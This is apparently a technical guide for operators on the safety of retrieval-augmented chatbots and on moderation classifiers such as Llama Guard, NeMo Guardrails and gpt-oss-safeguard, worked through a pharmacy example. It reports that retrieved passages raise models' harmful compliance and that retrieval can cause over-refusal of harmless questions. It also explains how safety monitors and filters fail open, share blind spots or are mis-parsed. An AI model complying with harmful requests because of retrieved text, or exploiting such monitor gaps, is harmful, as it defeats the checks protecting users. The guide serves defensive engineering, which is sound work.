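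Neither group tested these explanations directly, but a later experiment gives them some support. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models the same web pages in different ways and had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The average was 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool while handling the harmful request, 2.47 when the researchers put the page in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the request. Since the pages were identical, the difference must come from how the task was set up, but it was small and didn't appear in every model.

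Pages that warned or argued against the harmful behaviour also raised harmful compliance, by an average of 25% over the same models without a page. Both effects were strongest when the page was closely related to the request, which is a problem for operators because relevance is also what makes retrieval useful. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the harmful content came from the model rather than the page, which matches the second behaviour that An and colleagues observed.

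### Where the studies disagree

The two studies' results differ most on safe documents. An and colleagues found that these made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that same-topic articles clearly did so only for Qwen. The choice of questions may explain much of this difference. The newer benchmark contains requests for specific information and excludes requests to write harmful content or give specialised advice, such as legal or medical help. The older collection includes both. A model can use safe articles to write a misleading speech, but when asked for a specific fact that the articles lack, it can easily reply that they don't contain it. The studies also had no exact model version in common, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

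The evidence now points fairly clearly to the content of the added text, rather than its length, as the cause of unsafe behaviour. An and colleagues found that even one document changed a model's behaviour and that more documents increased the unsafe rate. Length could explain that increase, but random articles made models safer, and the condition with the most harmful answers used only a single article. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated length from content in agents that retrieve notes on their own past tasks, all of them harmless. Agents based on GPT-4o carried out 37% of a set of harmful browser tasks without notes, 51% with notes, and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead. Four other models showed the same pattern. Retrieving more notes also made the agents less safe, so adding passages can do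 harm through their content even if the extra length does not.

The studies agree that models differ, but they disagree on whether an operator can predict how. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Phi and Llama, the two safest models in the newer benchmark, fit that rule, but Qwen does not. It was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe when given the answer or articles on the same topic. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models from one to 27 billion parameters on SafeArena and found that size reduced the problem but did not remove it. With Wikipedia retrieval, the refusal rate rose from 24% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, which refused 91% without retrieval.

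### How much the automated judges explain

Language models did most of the labelling in all these studies, and they often disagree. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and another safety judge disagreed on 15% of responses, which is higher than the unsafe rate of most models in their table. Using the same judge with and without documents cancels some of the error, but not all of it, because retrieval also changes the kind of answer the judge reads. Suppose retrieval turns 60% of a model's responses from refusals into harmless summaries of Wikipedia, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of those summaries. The measured unsafe rate would rise by three percentage points even though none of the summaries was harmful. The cases that the researchers read themselves show that the effect is real, but its exact size is less certain.

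Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between three judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard reached 0.66, but ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. On questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of responses, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so an operator worried about fraud could get a nearly perfect result just by choosing it as the judge. Even so, the broad ranking of the four conditions was similar with each judge. Disagreement between judges therefore explains the different rates better than it explains the effect of having the answer in the prompt.

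The scoring rules also affect what a lower average means. On SafeArena, a response scored 5 only if it refused explicitly and gave an ethical or safety reason. A plain "I can't help with that" scored 4. Llama's average fell from 4.71 to 4.29, which could in principle happen if every answer was harmless but more of them gave less explanation. But Qwen averaged 3.78 and Mistral 3.62, so some of their responses must have scored 3 or less.

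The definition of harm is another problem. The 16 categories that An and colleagues used include tailored financial advice and unauthorised medical advice. A pharmacy's chatbot is partly meant to answer questions about medicines, so its operator might count a correct dosage from an approved leaflet as a success, while the judge would count it as a violation. An and colleagues make the same point about answering legal questions from a collection of statutes.

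### A test on the operator's own documents

Operators can't predict from published rates how a particular model will behave with a particular collection. The most useful check is to put the same harmful questions to the system with and without retrieval, using the operator's own documents, retriever and prompt template. For the pharmacy chain, some questions should come from a general test set and others should concern its own products, such as how to misuse them or get prescription medicines without a prescription. Everything else, including the model version and settings, should stay the same. It's best to switch the filters off, because they would hide changes in the model's own answers, and retrieved text can also affect the filters' labels.

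People who don't know which run produced an answer should check at least a sample of the judge's labels, including some "safe" ones. They should also record whether a refusal mentions the danger or only says that the documents lack the information. The results can go into a table like this one, which uses invented figures for 300 questions.

| | Safe with retrieval | Unsafe with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
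| Safe without retrieval | 281 | 16 |
| Unsafe without retrieval | 1 | 2 |

The unsafe rate rose from 1% (3 of 300 answers) to 6% (18 of 300). The two runs differ on 17 questions, with 16 answers becoming unsafe and one becoming safe. If retrieval made no difference, about as many answers should have become safe as unsafe, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,600 tests.

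The operator should then read the passages behind the 16 new failures. If a passage contains the harmful information, the operator can remove or edit it. If the passages are harmless and the model supplied the harmful information itself, editing the collection won't help, and the operator will need a different instruction, a different model or an output filter.

A set of harmless questions should go through the same two runs, because retrieval can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave two open models harmless questions with sets of passages, many of which included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. A pharmacy could have this problem with legitimate leaflets that describe overdoses and poisoning. Both sets of questions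 are worth running again whenever the model, the retriever or a large part of the collection changes.

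## Attaching a moderation classifier before and after the model

A moderation classifier checks the text itself, so it may catch a harmful answer whether the harm came from a document or from the model's training. The operator has to choose a classifier, decide which texts to send to it, and write code to handle its results, including missing or unusable ones.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

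Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further to write short verdicts instead of conversation. For the first version, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's models wrote both cooperative and refusing responses, and Meta's red team, whose members look for failures in AI systems, labelled each message and each response. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. Just over half of the messages were safe. Of the rest, 3,915 concerned criminal planning but only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm, which is very few examples for a category that matters a great deal to a pharmacy.

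Every time the classifier runs, it receives a prompt with four parts:

- the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the model's responses
- a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of each
- the conversation
- the output format

The classifier should output "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second. The same classifier checks both user prompts and model replies, and only the wording of the task changes. In the tiger example, it should label the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with the code O3 for criminal planning.

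The first word also supplies a score. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard. If nearly all the probability falls on those two, then

score = P(unsafe) = exp(u) / [exp(u) + exp(s)]

where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe". An operator who needs only the score can stop the classifier after one token.

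Inan and colleagues also trained the model to judge by the list of categories in the prompt. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers so the model could not memorise them. An operator can therefore drop or reword a category, or add two to four examples for each category, without retraining. How well the classifier applies the new wording still needs testing.

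The latest version is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, a page last updated in July 2025, reproduces much of Meta's documentation. Meta built the classifier from a larger chat model, Llama 4 Scout. Each specialised layer of Scout has one component that processes every token and sixteen that process only some. Meta kept the first and removed the other sixteen. The new list has 14 categories, S1 to S14. In NVIDIA's sample, the classifier labels a question about making a bomb "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons.

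Operators should check which version their software loads. For instance, a wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's documentation supports Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, because the wrapper handles only text.

### Two messages and a reply

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses Llama Guard 4 as its input filter. One customer asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take with her cold remedy. Another, who could be a worried parent or someone in crisis, asks how many are dangerous. The logits in this example are invented.

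| Question | Logit of "safe" | Logit of "unsafe" | Score | Written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many can I take with my cold remedy? | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.002 | safe |
| How many are dangerous? | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.40 | safe |

The classifier writes whichever word is more probable, so both customers' messages get the same verdict, and only the scores show that the second was a close call. A slightly different wording might have raised the logit of "unsafe" to 4.4 and the score to 0.60, changing the verdict to "unsafe" with category S11, suicide and self-harm. If the code keeps the score as well as the word, it can handle close calls differently, for example by sending the message to a pharmacist or adding a helpline number to the reply.

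Suppose the model tells the second customer that adults should take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, and that anyone who has taken more needs medical help immediately. This is a good answer, but the output filter may well block it, because category S6, "specialized advice", covers responses that contain medical advice, even correct advice from a pharmacy. Rewording S6 is probably better than deleting it, because the category also covers statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe, which the pharmacy wants to catch. The grounding check still has to verify the dose.

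### Other ways to build a classifier

NVIDIA's main guard model has the same basic design as Llama Guard. According to *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), NVIDIA adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 23 categories and nine languages. One call can classify both the customer's message and the model's response, and the verdict comes as JSON, a structured text format, with a separate field for each. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks in Hindi for an assault rifle and the model refuses. The verdict marks the user's message "unsafe" and the response "safe". An output filter should therefore act on the response field, because code that looked for "unsafe" anywhere in the verdict would block the refusal.

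These generative classifiers can follow a changed policy and draw on a large model's knowledge of language, but they are expensive for a program that produces one word. A small encoder classifier writes nothing. It turns the text into a vector, and a final layer converts the vector into a probability for each category. The overall score is usually the highest of these,

score = max(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>)

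so a message with 0.05 for violence and 0.62 for self-harm scores 0.62. Adding a category means collecting labelled examples and retraining. For a narrow and stable task this may be worth the effort. In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company advises that traditional classifiers are faster and cheaper than its own reasoning classifier, and that one trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its particular task.

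Another way to save memory is to reuse the underlying model. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, point out that a chat model and a separate guard model duplicate much of the same ability to understand language. They leave the chat model's weights alone and train an adapter, a set of small matrices that the software can switch on and off. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter replaces it with

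W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and, say, eight columns, and A has eight rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together have only 65,536 numbers. With the adapter off, the model writes answers as before. With it on, and with a different final layer, the same model classifies text.

The adapter that Elesedy and colleagues trained for Llama 3 8B on one set of conversations added 3.4 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for the original Llama Guard. The clearest saving is in memory. Because the adapter changes the model's internal values, the text has to pass through the network a second time for classification. The method requires access to the model's weights, which suits open-weight models. However, the categories are fixed, and an operator who switches to another chat model will need another adapter.

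OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in two sizes in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the release a research preview. The operator writes a policy and supplies it with each text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a label. OpenAI recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples near the boundary. For the pharmacy, the criteria might include:

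> Violates (1): The customer asks for a prescription medicine without a prescription, or asks about a harmful dose and mentions wanting to hurt themselves or someone else.
>
> Safe (0): The customer asks about a normal dose, a dose taken by mistake, or the signs of an overdose.

This policy separates the worried parent from the customer who reveals an intention to do harm, which a general self-harm category may not do. In early tests, OpenAI found that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the classifier could handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy slightly. The classifier can return the rule it applied and a short reason, which helps staff review its decisions. Staff still need to compare the reason with the text, because the classifier generates the reason like any other output.

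Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard both take their categories of harm from the prompt, so OpenAI somewhat overstates the difference when it describes models such as Llama Guard as "prebaked", with built-in definitions of harm. But Meta trained Llama Guard mainly on one list, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to work from whatever policy it receives. gpt-oss-safeguard can be slower because it may write a long chain of reasoning before the label. OpenAI itself first runs small classifiers that catch nearly everything relevant, and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model.

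### Before the model

An input filter can stop a request before the underlying model uses any computing time on it. But it has to classify the request before the response exists, and usually before the retriever has chosen any passages. If the application sends it only the latest message, it also lacks the earlier conversation, which it would need to classify a question like "And how many for a child?"

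The prompt often doesn't reveal the user's purpose either. Whether to block a doubtful question before it reaches the model is partly a matter of policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that public test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. The team suspects that some test designers let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others want to block it at the source. In some of Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard 4, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

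Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for such cases. The team trained pairs of classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe text, which made one stricter than the other. They then gave the new label to texts on which the two disagreed and used these as training examples. An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. The pharmacy might instead pass these conversations to a person.

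### After the model, while the customer waits

An output filter checks the model's response, preferably together with the question. This means the model can try to answer a doubtful question, and the filter blocks the answer only if it is harmful. But chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. If the classifier needs the complete answer, users have to wait until it is finished before they see any of it.

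A compromise is to check the answer in chunks. The software described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* collects 200 tokens by default and sends them to the classifier with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence across the boundary stays whole. The customer sees each chunk before it is checked by default, but the operator can choose to show it only afterward.

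Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.3 seconds. The choices for a 600-token answer are as follows.

| Arrangement | Wait for the first text | Number of checks | Unchecked text shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first | 12.3 seconds | 1 | None |
| Check each 200-token chunk first | 4.3 seconds | 3 | None |
| Show each 200-token chunk, then check | 4.0 seconds | 3 | Up to 200 tokens |
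| Check each 50-token chunk first | 1.3 seconds | 12 | None |
| Show each 50-token chunk, then check | 1.0 second | 12 | Up to 50 tokens |

Showing text before checking it saves only the time the check takes, because the software still waits for the chunk to fill. Smaller chunks save much more time. For a pharmacy, the fourth row looks better than the default, provided its hardware can handle the additional checks. However, smaller chunks make the checks less accurate, because each one covers less of the answer. Even with the default settings, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so the classifier never checks a dose at token 100 together with the advice at token 390 that makes it dangerous.

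Sending the whole answer so far to the classifier each time would solve this, but the work grows quickly. For an answer of n tokens in chunks of c tokens, the classifier processes

c × (1 + 2 + … + n/c) = n(n/c + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 640 tokens in chunks of 32, that is 6,720 tokens, more than ten times the length of the answer, unless the software can reuse earlier computation.

Stream Qwen3Guard avoids reprocessing earlier tokens by keeping an internal record of them, so it processes each token only once. Small classification layers at the end of the network label each token. To prevent a single stray label from ending an answer, the model flags the answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

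Training such a classifier requires knowing where in an answer the harm begins. For each point in a harmful response, the Qwen Team had several language models continue the text from there. The team labelled everything as harmful from the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were harmful and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. The other model's judgement matters because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this labelling. It also describes SCM, a streaming classifier that typically reads the internal values a model produces while writing, rather than the finished text.

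In 813 responses that people had marked sentence by sentence, the first alarm fell within the sentence where the harm began about 86% of the time. Even then, the customer may already have seen part of that sentence. Detection was slower in responses that included the model's written reasoning, where 66.8% of alarms came within the first 128 tokens. The streaming version also scored about two points lower on average than the generative version, which judges complete text.

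Whichever method the operator uses, the application has to handle interrupted answers. NVIDIA's software ends the stream with a JSON error message. A customer who has read half an answer about a medicine needs something better, such as a notice that the answer was withdrawn and a way to reach a pharmacist. The application should also remove the visible text where it can.

### Retrieved passages and tool calls

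A classifier can also check passages before they enter the prompt, but this does not replace the output filter. An and colleagues cautioned that the classifier may be less accurate on documents than on responses. Checking each passage once, when it enters the collection, usually takes less compute than checking at query time, where five passages of 400 tokens add 2,000 tokens of checking to every question. Checking at query time makes sense mainly for live web results, which nobody can check in advance.

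Tool calls need a check before they run, because an output filter that reads only the final reply runs too late to stop an order or a file deletion. Llama Guard 4's category for this, S14, covers only abuse of code interpreters, which run programs for the model. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes checking calls at a gateway that all of an agent's tools share, so that the operator defines the rules once. A moderation classifier will miss many harmful actions because their text is unremarkable. For example, an order for 40 packs of paracetamol contains no forbidden words, and an ordinary quantity limit would stop it more reliably. Tool output also becomes part of the prompt, so it needs the same treatment as a retrieved passage.

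### Memory and time

The memory a classifier's weights occupy is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes.

| Classifier | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard adapter for Llama 3 8B | 3.4 million | 7 MB |
| Smallest Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB |
| Largest Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 16 GB |
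| NVIDIA's safety guard v3 | 8 billion | 16 GB |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 GB |

Processing the text takes some additional memory. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a model with eight billion parameters, Llama Guard 4 needs more memory than the model it protects. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion parameters but fits on a 16 GB graphics card, as TechInformed reported, because OpenAI distributes the weights in compressed form.

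One copy of a classifier can check both input and output, so adding an output filter to an input filter need not take more memory for weights. It does take more time, and a busy service may need extra copies to keep up. The input check delays every answer unless the operator starts the underlying model at the same time and discards the model's output when the filter blocks the message.

### How an orchestration framework calls the classifier

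Operators can write the connecting code themselves or use an orchestration framework, which runs the checks in order and acts on the results. NVIDIA publishes an open-source framework called NeMo Guardrails, whose rules are known as rails. The original paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), presents rails as a supplement to a model's own safety training and advises operators to test the rails thoroughly before deploying an application.

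According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, the operator's configuration has three main components. One assigns models to tasks, such as a particular guard model to content safety. Another contains the prompt for each check, and the last lists the rails to run on inputs and outputs. A message to the pharmacy's chatbot would then take this route:

1. The application sends the message to the framework, which puts it into the guard model's prompt.
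2. The guard model writes its verdict.
3. A parser, a short program that extracts the decision from the text, converts the verdict into true or false and, for some guard models, a list of violated policies.
4. If the message is unsafe, the framework returns a refusal and never calls the underlying model. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* describes an option to write the refusal in the customer's language.
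5. If the message is safe, the underlying model answers, and the output rail checks the answer in the same way.

Installing the framework does not turn on any of these checks. NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* lists a built-in configuration called "default" that passes every request straight to the model. Another, called "content-safety", runs NVIDIA's safety guard v3 on both inputs and outputs. An operator could easily pick "default" and believe the chatbot has a filter.

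Step 3 is also easy to get wrong. One of NVIDIA's parsers looks for keywords, and it counts "unsafe" or "yes" as unsafe, and "safe" or "no" as safe. Since "unsafe" contains "safe", the parser has to check for "unsafe" first. The meaning of "yes" depends on the question in the prompt. If an operator rewrites the prompt to ask whether a message is acceptable, the parser will still count "yes" as unsafe, so the system will block harmless messages and admit harmful ones. NVIDIA warns operators to change the parser when they change the question.

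### When no usable verdict arrives

Sometimes the classifier crashes, takes too long, or returns output the parser can't read. A system that then lets the text through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. The operator may never have deliberately chosen between the two, because the software already has a default.

Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard treats a text as unsafe only if the verdict contains "unsafe". A text with an empty or garbled verdict therefore passes, so the wrapper fails open. NVIDIA documents a parser for another kind of verdict that returns "harmful" when it can't find a readable answer, so it fails closed. An operator who switched from one to the other could change how the system handles unreadable verdicts without noticing.

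Operators need a rule for when a check fails to run. By default, guardrail software from the security company Mend continues and records the failure in the results. A strict setting raises an error instead, which lets the application block the message. Operators should treat a timeout as a failed check. After a set limit, perhaps two seconds, the application can retry once and then follow the operator's rule.

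Suppose the pharmacy receives 20,000 messages a day, the classifier is unavailable for 0.5% of them, and one message in a hundred is harmful. Failing closed blocks about 99 harmless messages a day. Failing open sends about one harmful message a day to the model, which may refuse it anyway, so failing open looks reasonable for the input filter. But the average doesn't show long outages, and hostile users who notice that the filter is down may send far more harmful messages than usual.

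The output filter is often the last check before a response reaches the customer, so it is safer for it to fail closed. The input filter can fail open and rely on the output filter to catch what it misses, but only if the two can fail independently. When one copy of Llama Guard serves both, a single crash removes both checks, so the input filter should also fail closed or fall back on a small classifier that runs on a separate machine.

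When the system fails closed, it should also tell the customer that the service is temporarily unavailable and give the pharmacy's phone number and an emergency number. A reply like "I can't help with that" suggests that the customer did something wrong. The logs should give a failed check its own label instead of counting it as "safe" or "unsafe", since otherwise a filter outage could look like a period without harmful messages. The simplest test is to stop the classifier on a copy of the system and send a message that it would normally block.

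## Choosing a classifier and setting its threshold

A moderation classifier will miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones, even when every check runs and the parser reads every verdict correctly. The balance between these errors depends partly on the threshold, the score at which the application blocks a message. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through. Published evaluation scores often don't show this trade-off, and they seldom come from traffic like the operator's own.

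### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

A test on labelled messages sorts them into four groups.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless message | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

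precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, which is low if either is low. Some benchmarks also report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

Recall depends only on the harmful messages and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones, so neither changes with the proportions of the test set. Precision does. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, then

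precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

and F1 changes along with it. Many test sets are roughly half harmful, while most real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. The effect can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented classifiers.

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1, half the messages harmful | F1, 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 1% | 94% | 46% |
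| Classifier B | 98% | 5% | 97% | 16% |

An operator who chose by the balanced test would pick B. If 0.5% of 100,000 messages were harmful, B would catch 40 more harmful messages than A but also block 3,980 more harmless ones.

### A filter on 100,000 messages a day

Suppose a service uses classifier A on that traffic. The classifier catches 450 of the 500 harmful messages. It also wrongly blocks 995 of the 99,500 harmless ones, so only 450 of its 1,445 blocks, or 31%, are correct.

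Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 500 harmful messages would raise precision only to 33%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall would reduce wrongful blocks to about 100 and raise precision to 82%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point with an email filter that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers. If the false positive rate is actually 1.5%, the reviewers get 750, although the filter's score on a balanced test would barely change.

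Harmful answers are usually even rarer than harmful requests, because the underlying model refuses many of those requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts were malicious, but only 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.7%) were harmful. At that ratio of harmful answers to malicious prompts, 500 harmful requests would produce about 35 harmful answers. An output filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 31 of them and wrongly withhold about 1,000 of 100,000 harmless answers.

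### Why recall falls as the threshold rises

The 82% figure depends on recall staying at 90%, but recall would probably fall. To cut wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all the harmless messages that were being blocked. Many harmful messages that were being blocked would then pass too.

In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple measured how large the drop can be. They trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and averaged the results over nine test sets.

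| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

With its reasoning switched off, the classifier caught 40.0% at the 1% rate, although reasoning gave better accuracy overall. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict was wrong, and no threshold can separate wrong verdicts from right ones when they score equally high. In one case, the estimated probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the classifier wrote out its reasoning.

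*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares GuardReasoner-1B, a classifier with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, with LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Na trained LeanGuard on the same 127,465 examples as GuardReasoner, with the reasoning removed. The two models' average F1 scores were almost equal, at 82.9% for LeanGuard and 82.05% for GuardReasoner. But at a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. At those rates, LeanGuard would catch 224 of the 500 harmful messages in the worked example and GuardReasoner about 50, each with 995 wrongful blocks. LeanGuard also needs roughly a hundredth of the computation.

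The two models differ in architecture and original training as well as in reasoning, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the gap. Apple's result is better evidence of reasoning's effect because it came from one model used in both modes. Na also trained the same Llama model both ways, and it reached an F1 of 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. But the standard test sets mostly require a simple judgement, and Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several steps or combine rules, the kind OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for.

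An operator considering a reasoning classifier should look at its scores first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold.

### Adding a second filter

A second filter helps only if it catches harmful messages that the first one misses. Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first let through, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both miss the same messages, together they still miss 10%. On 500 harmful messages a day, they would miss 5 in the first case and 50 in the second.

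Using two filters increases wrongful blocks, because either filter can block a message on its own. If their errors are independent and each has a false positive rate of 1%, the pair wrongly blocks 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless messages, or about 1,980 a day, compared with 995 for one filter.

Real filters tend to make the same mistakes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, four of them guard models and three that read the underlying model's internal values. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On 344 harmful requests that the underlying model would answer, the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 at a 1% false positive rate. The best pair missed 108, but it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. With its threshold loosened to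 the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding the second monitor caught only eight more requests. Among pairs that flagged a request whenever either monitor did, none outperformed gpt-oss-safeguard alone when Karne held the pair's total false positive rate to 1%.

Many guard models train on the same few public collections, such as WildGuard and Aegis, so they probably learn the same cues and have the same gaps. Filters can also overlap with the underlying model's refusal training. In Karne's test, all four guard models caught a larger share of the requests that the underlying model refused than of those it answered, so a filter's recall on a test set overstates what it adds to the system. An input filter and an output filter read different texts, which may make their errors less alike. The operator can check this by comparing the share of harmful test conversations that get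 past both filters with the product of their two miss rates.

### What a benchmark average can tell an operator

In 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared current guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells such models and had several in the test. The firm describes its analysis as independent. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used 7,232 prompts from three public collections:

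- 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written prompts
- 5,083 from ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic
- 450 from XSTest, with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones

The headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so an XSTest prompt has roughly 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt, although only ToxicChat consists of real traffic. Even ToxicChat may have a far higher share of toxic messages than a pharmacy's traffic. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 87% on ToxicChat, compared with 31% in the worked example.

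The test covers prompts only, so it is weak evidence about output filters. It also records each model's answer as just "safe" or "unsafe", which limits the comparison to default settings. A model may have low recall because its default threshold flags few prompts, and a different threshold might move it up the ranking. The separate charts for recall and specificity are therefore more useful than the average. They show that some models catch more unsafe prompts but block more safe ones. Artificial Analysis recommends high recall for clinical tools and high specificity for consumer chat. The pharmacy chain's chatbot is both, so the chain has to decide which errors matter more.

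### When the classifier enforces someone else's policy

A classifier can do well on every public benchmark and still fail at an operator's task. The gaming platform Roblox tested this with its own rules, whose 25 categories cover matters such as political figures, requests for donations and attempts to lead users to other sites. For *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), Nandwana, Lim and colleagues collected 2,872 exchanges from internal testing. Three policy experts labelled each exchange, and a label counted only if two agreed. The table shows F1 scores.

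| Classifier | ToxicChat | XSTest | Roblox's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.9% | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | 94.4% | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 59.5% | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 75.7% | 94.9% | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 70.2% | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 79.6% |

About 31% of the exchanges broke a rule, so a program that flagged every exchange would have scored 47%, higher than four of these models did. Those four must have missed most of the violations, presumably because the models were never trained to flag many of them.

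Roblox's model did best on a test the company built around its own policy, and much of the model's training data was synthetic data based on the same policy. When Nandwana and colleagues left out the synthetic data and trained only on public datasets, the score fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Knowledge of the policy therefore mattered more than general skill at moderation. GPT-4o did fairly well without such training, which suggests that a capable general model can be a reasonable starting point for an unusual policy.

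Two operators can also ban the same kinds of content but differ in how severe it must be before they block it. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five levels of severity and tested classifiers under strict, moderate and loose rules. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose rules than under the strict ones, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each set of rules. A likely reason is that an ordinary classifier's score reflects how likely a text is to be unsafe, so a mild insult can score as high as a death threat. The researchers' own classifier, also called FlexGuard, instead scores severity from 0 to 100.

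Some of the 19.2% may come from F1 itself, which depends on the share of test items that are harmful. Half of the items count as harmful under the strict rules, but only a quarter do under the loose ones. If a classifier had 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate under both sets of rules, its F1 would still fall from 90% to 82%.

### Languages

English results can be a poor guide to other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of policies for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97%. But in *CREST* (2025), the developers of a multilingual classifier report that it scored nearly as well in less widely used languages as in its training languages, even in languages it had never seen.

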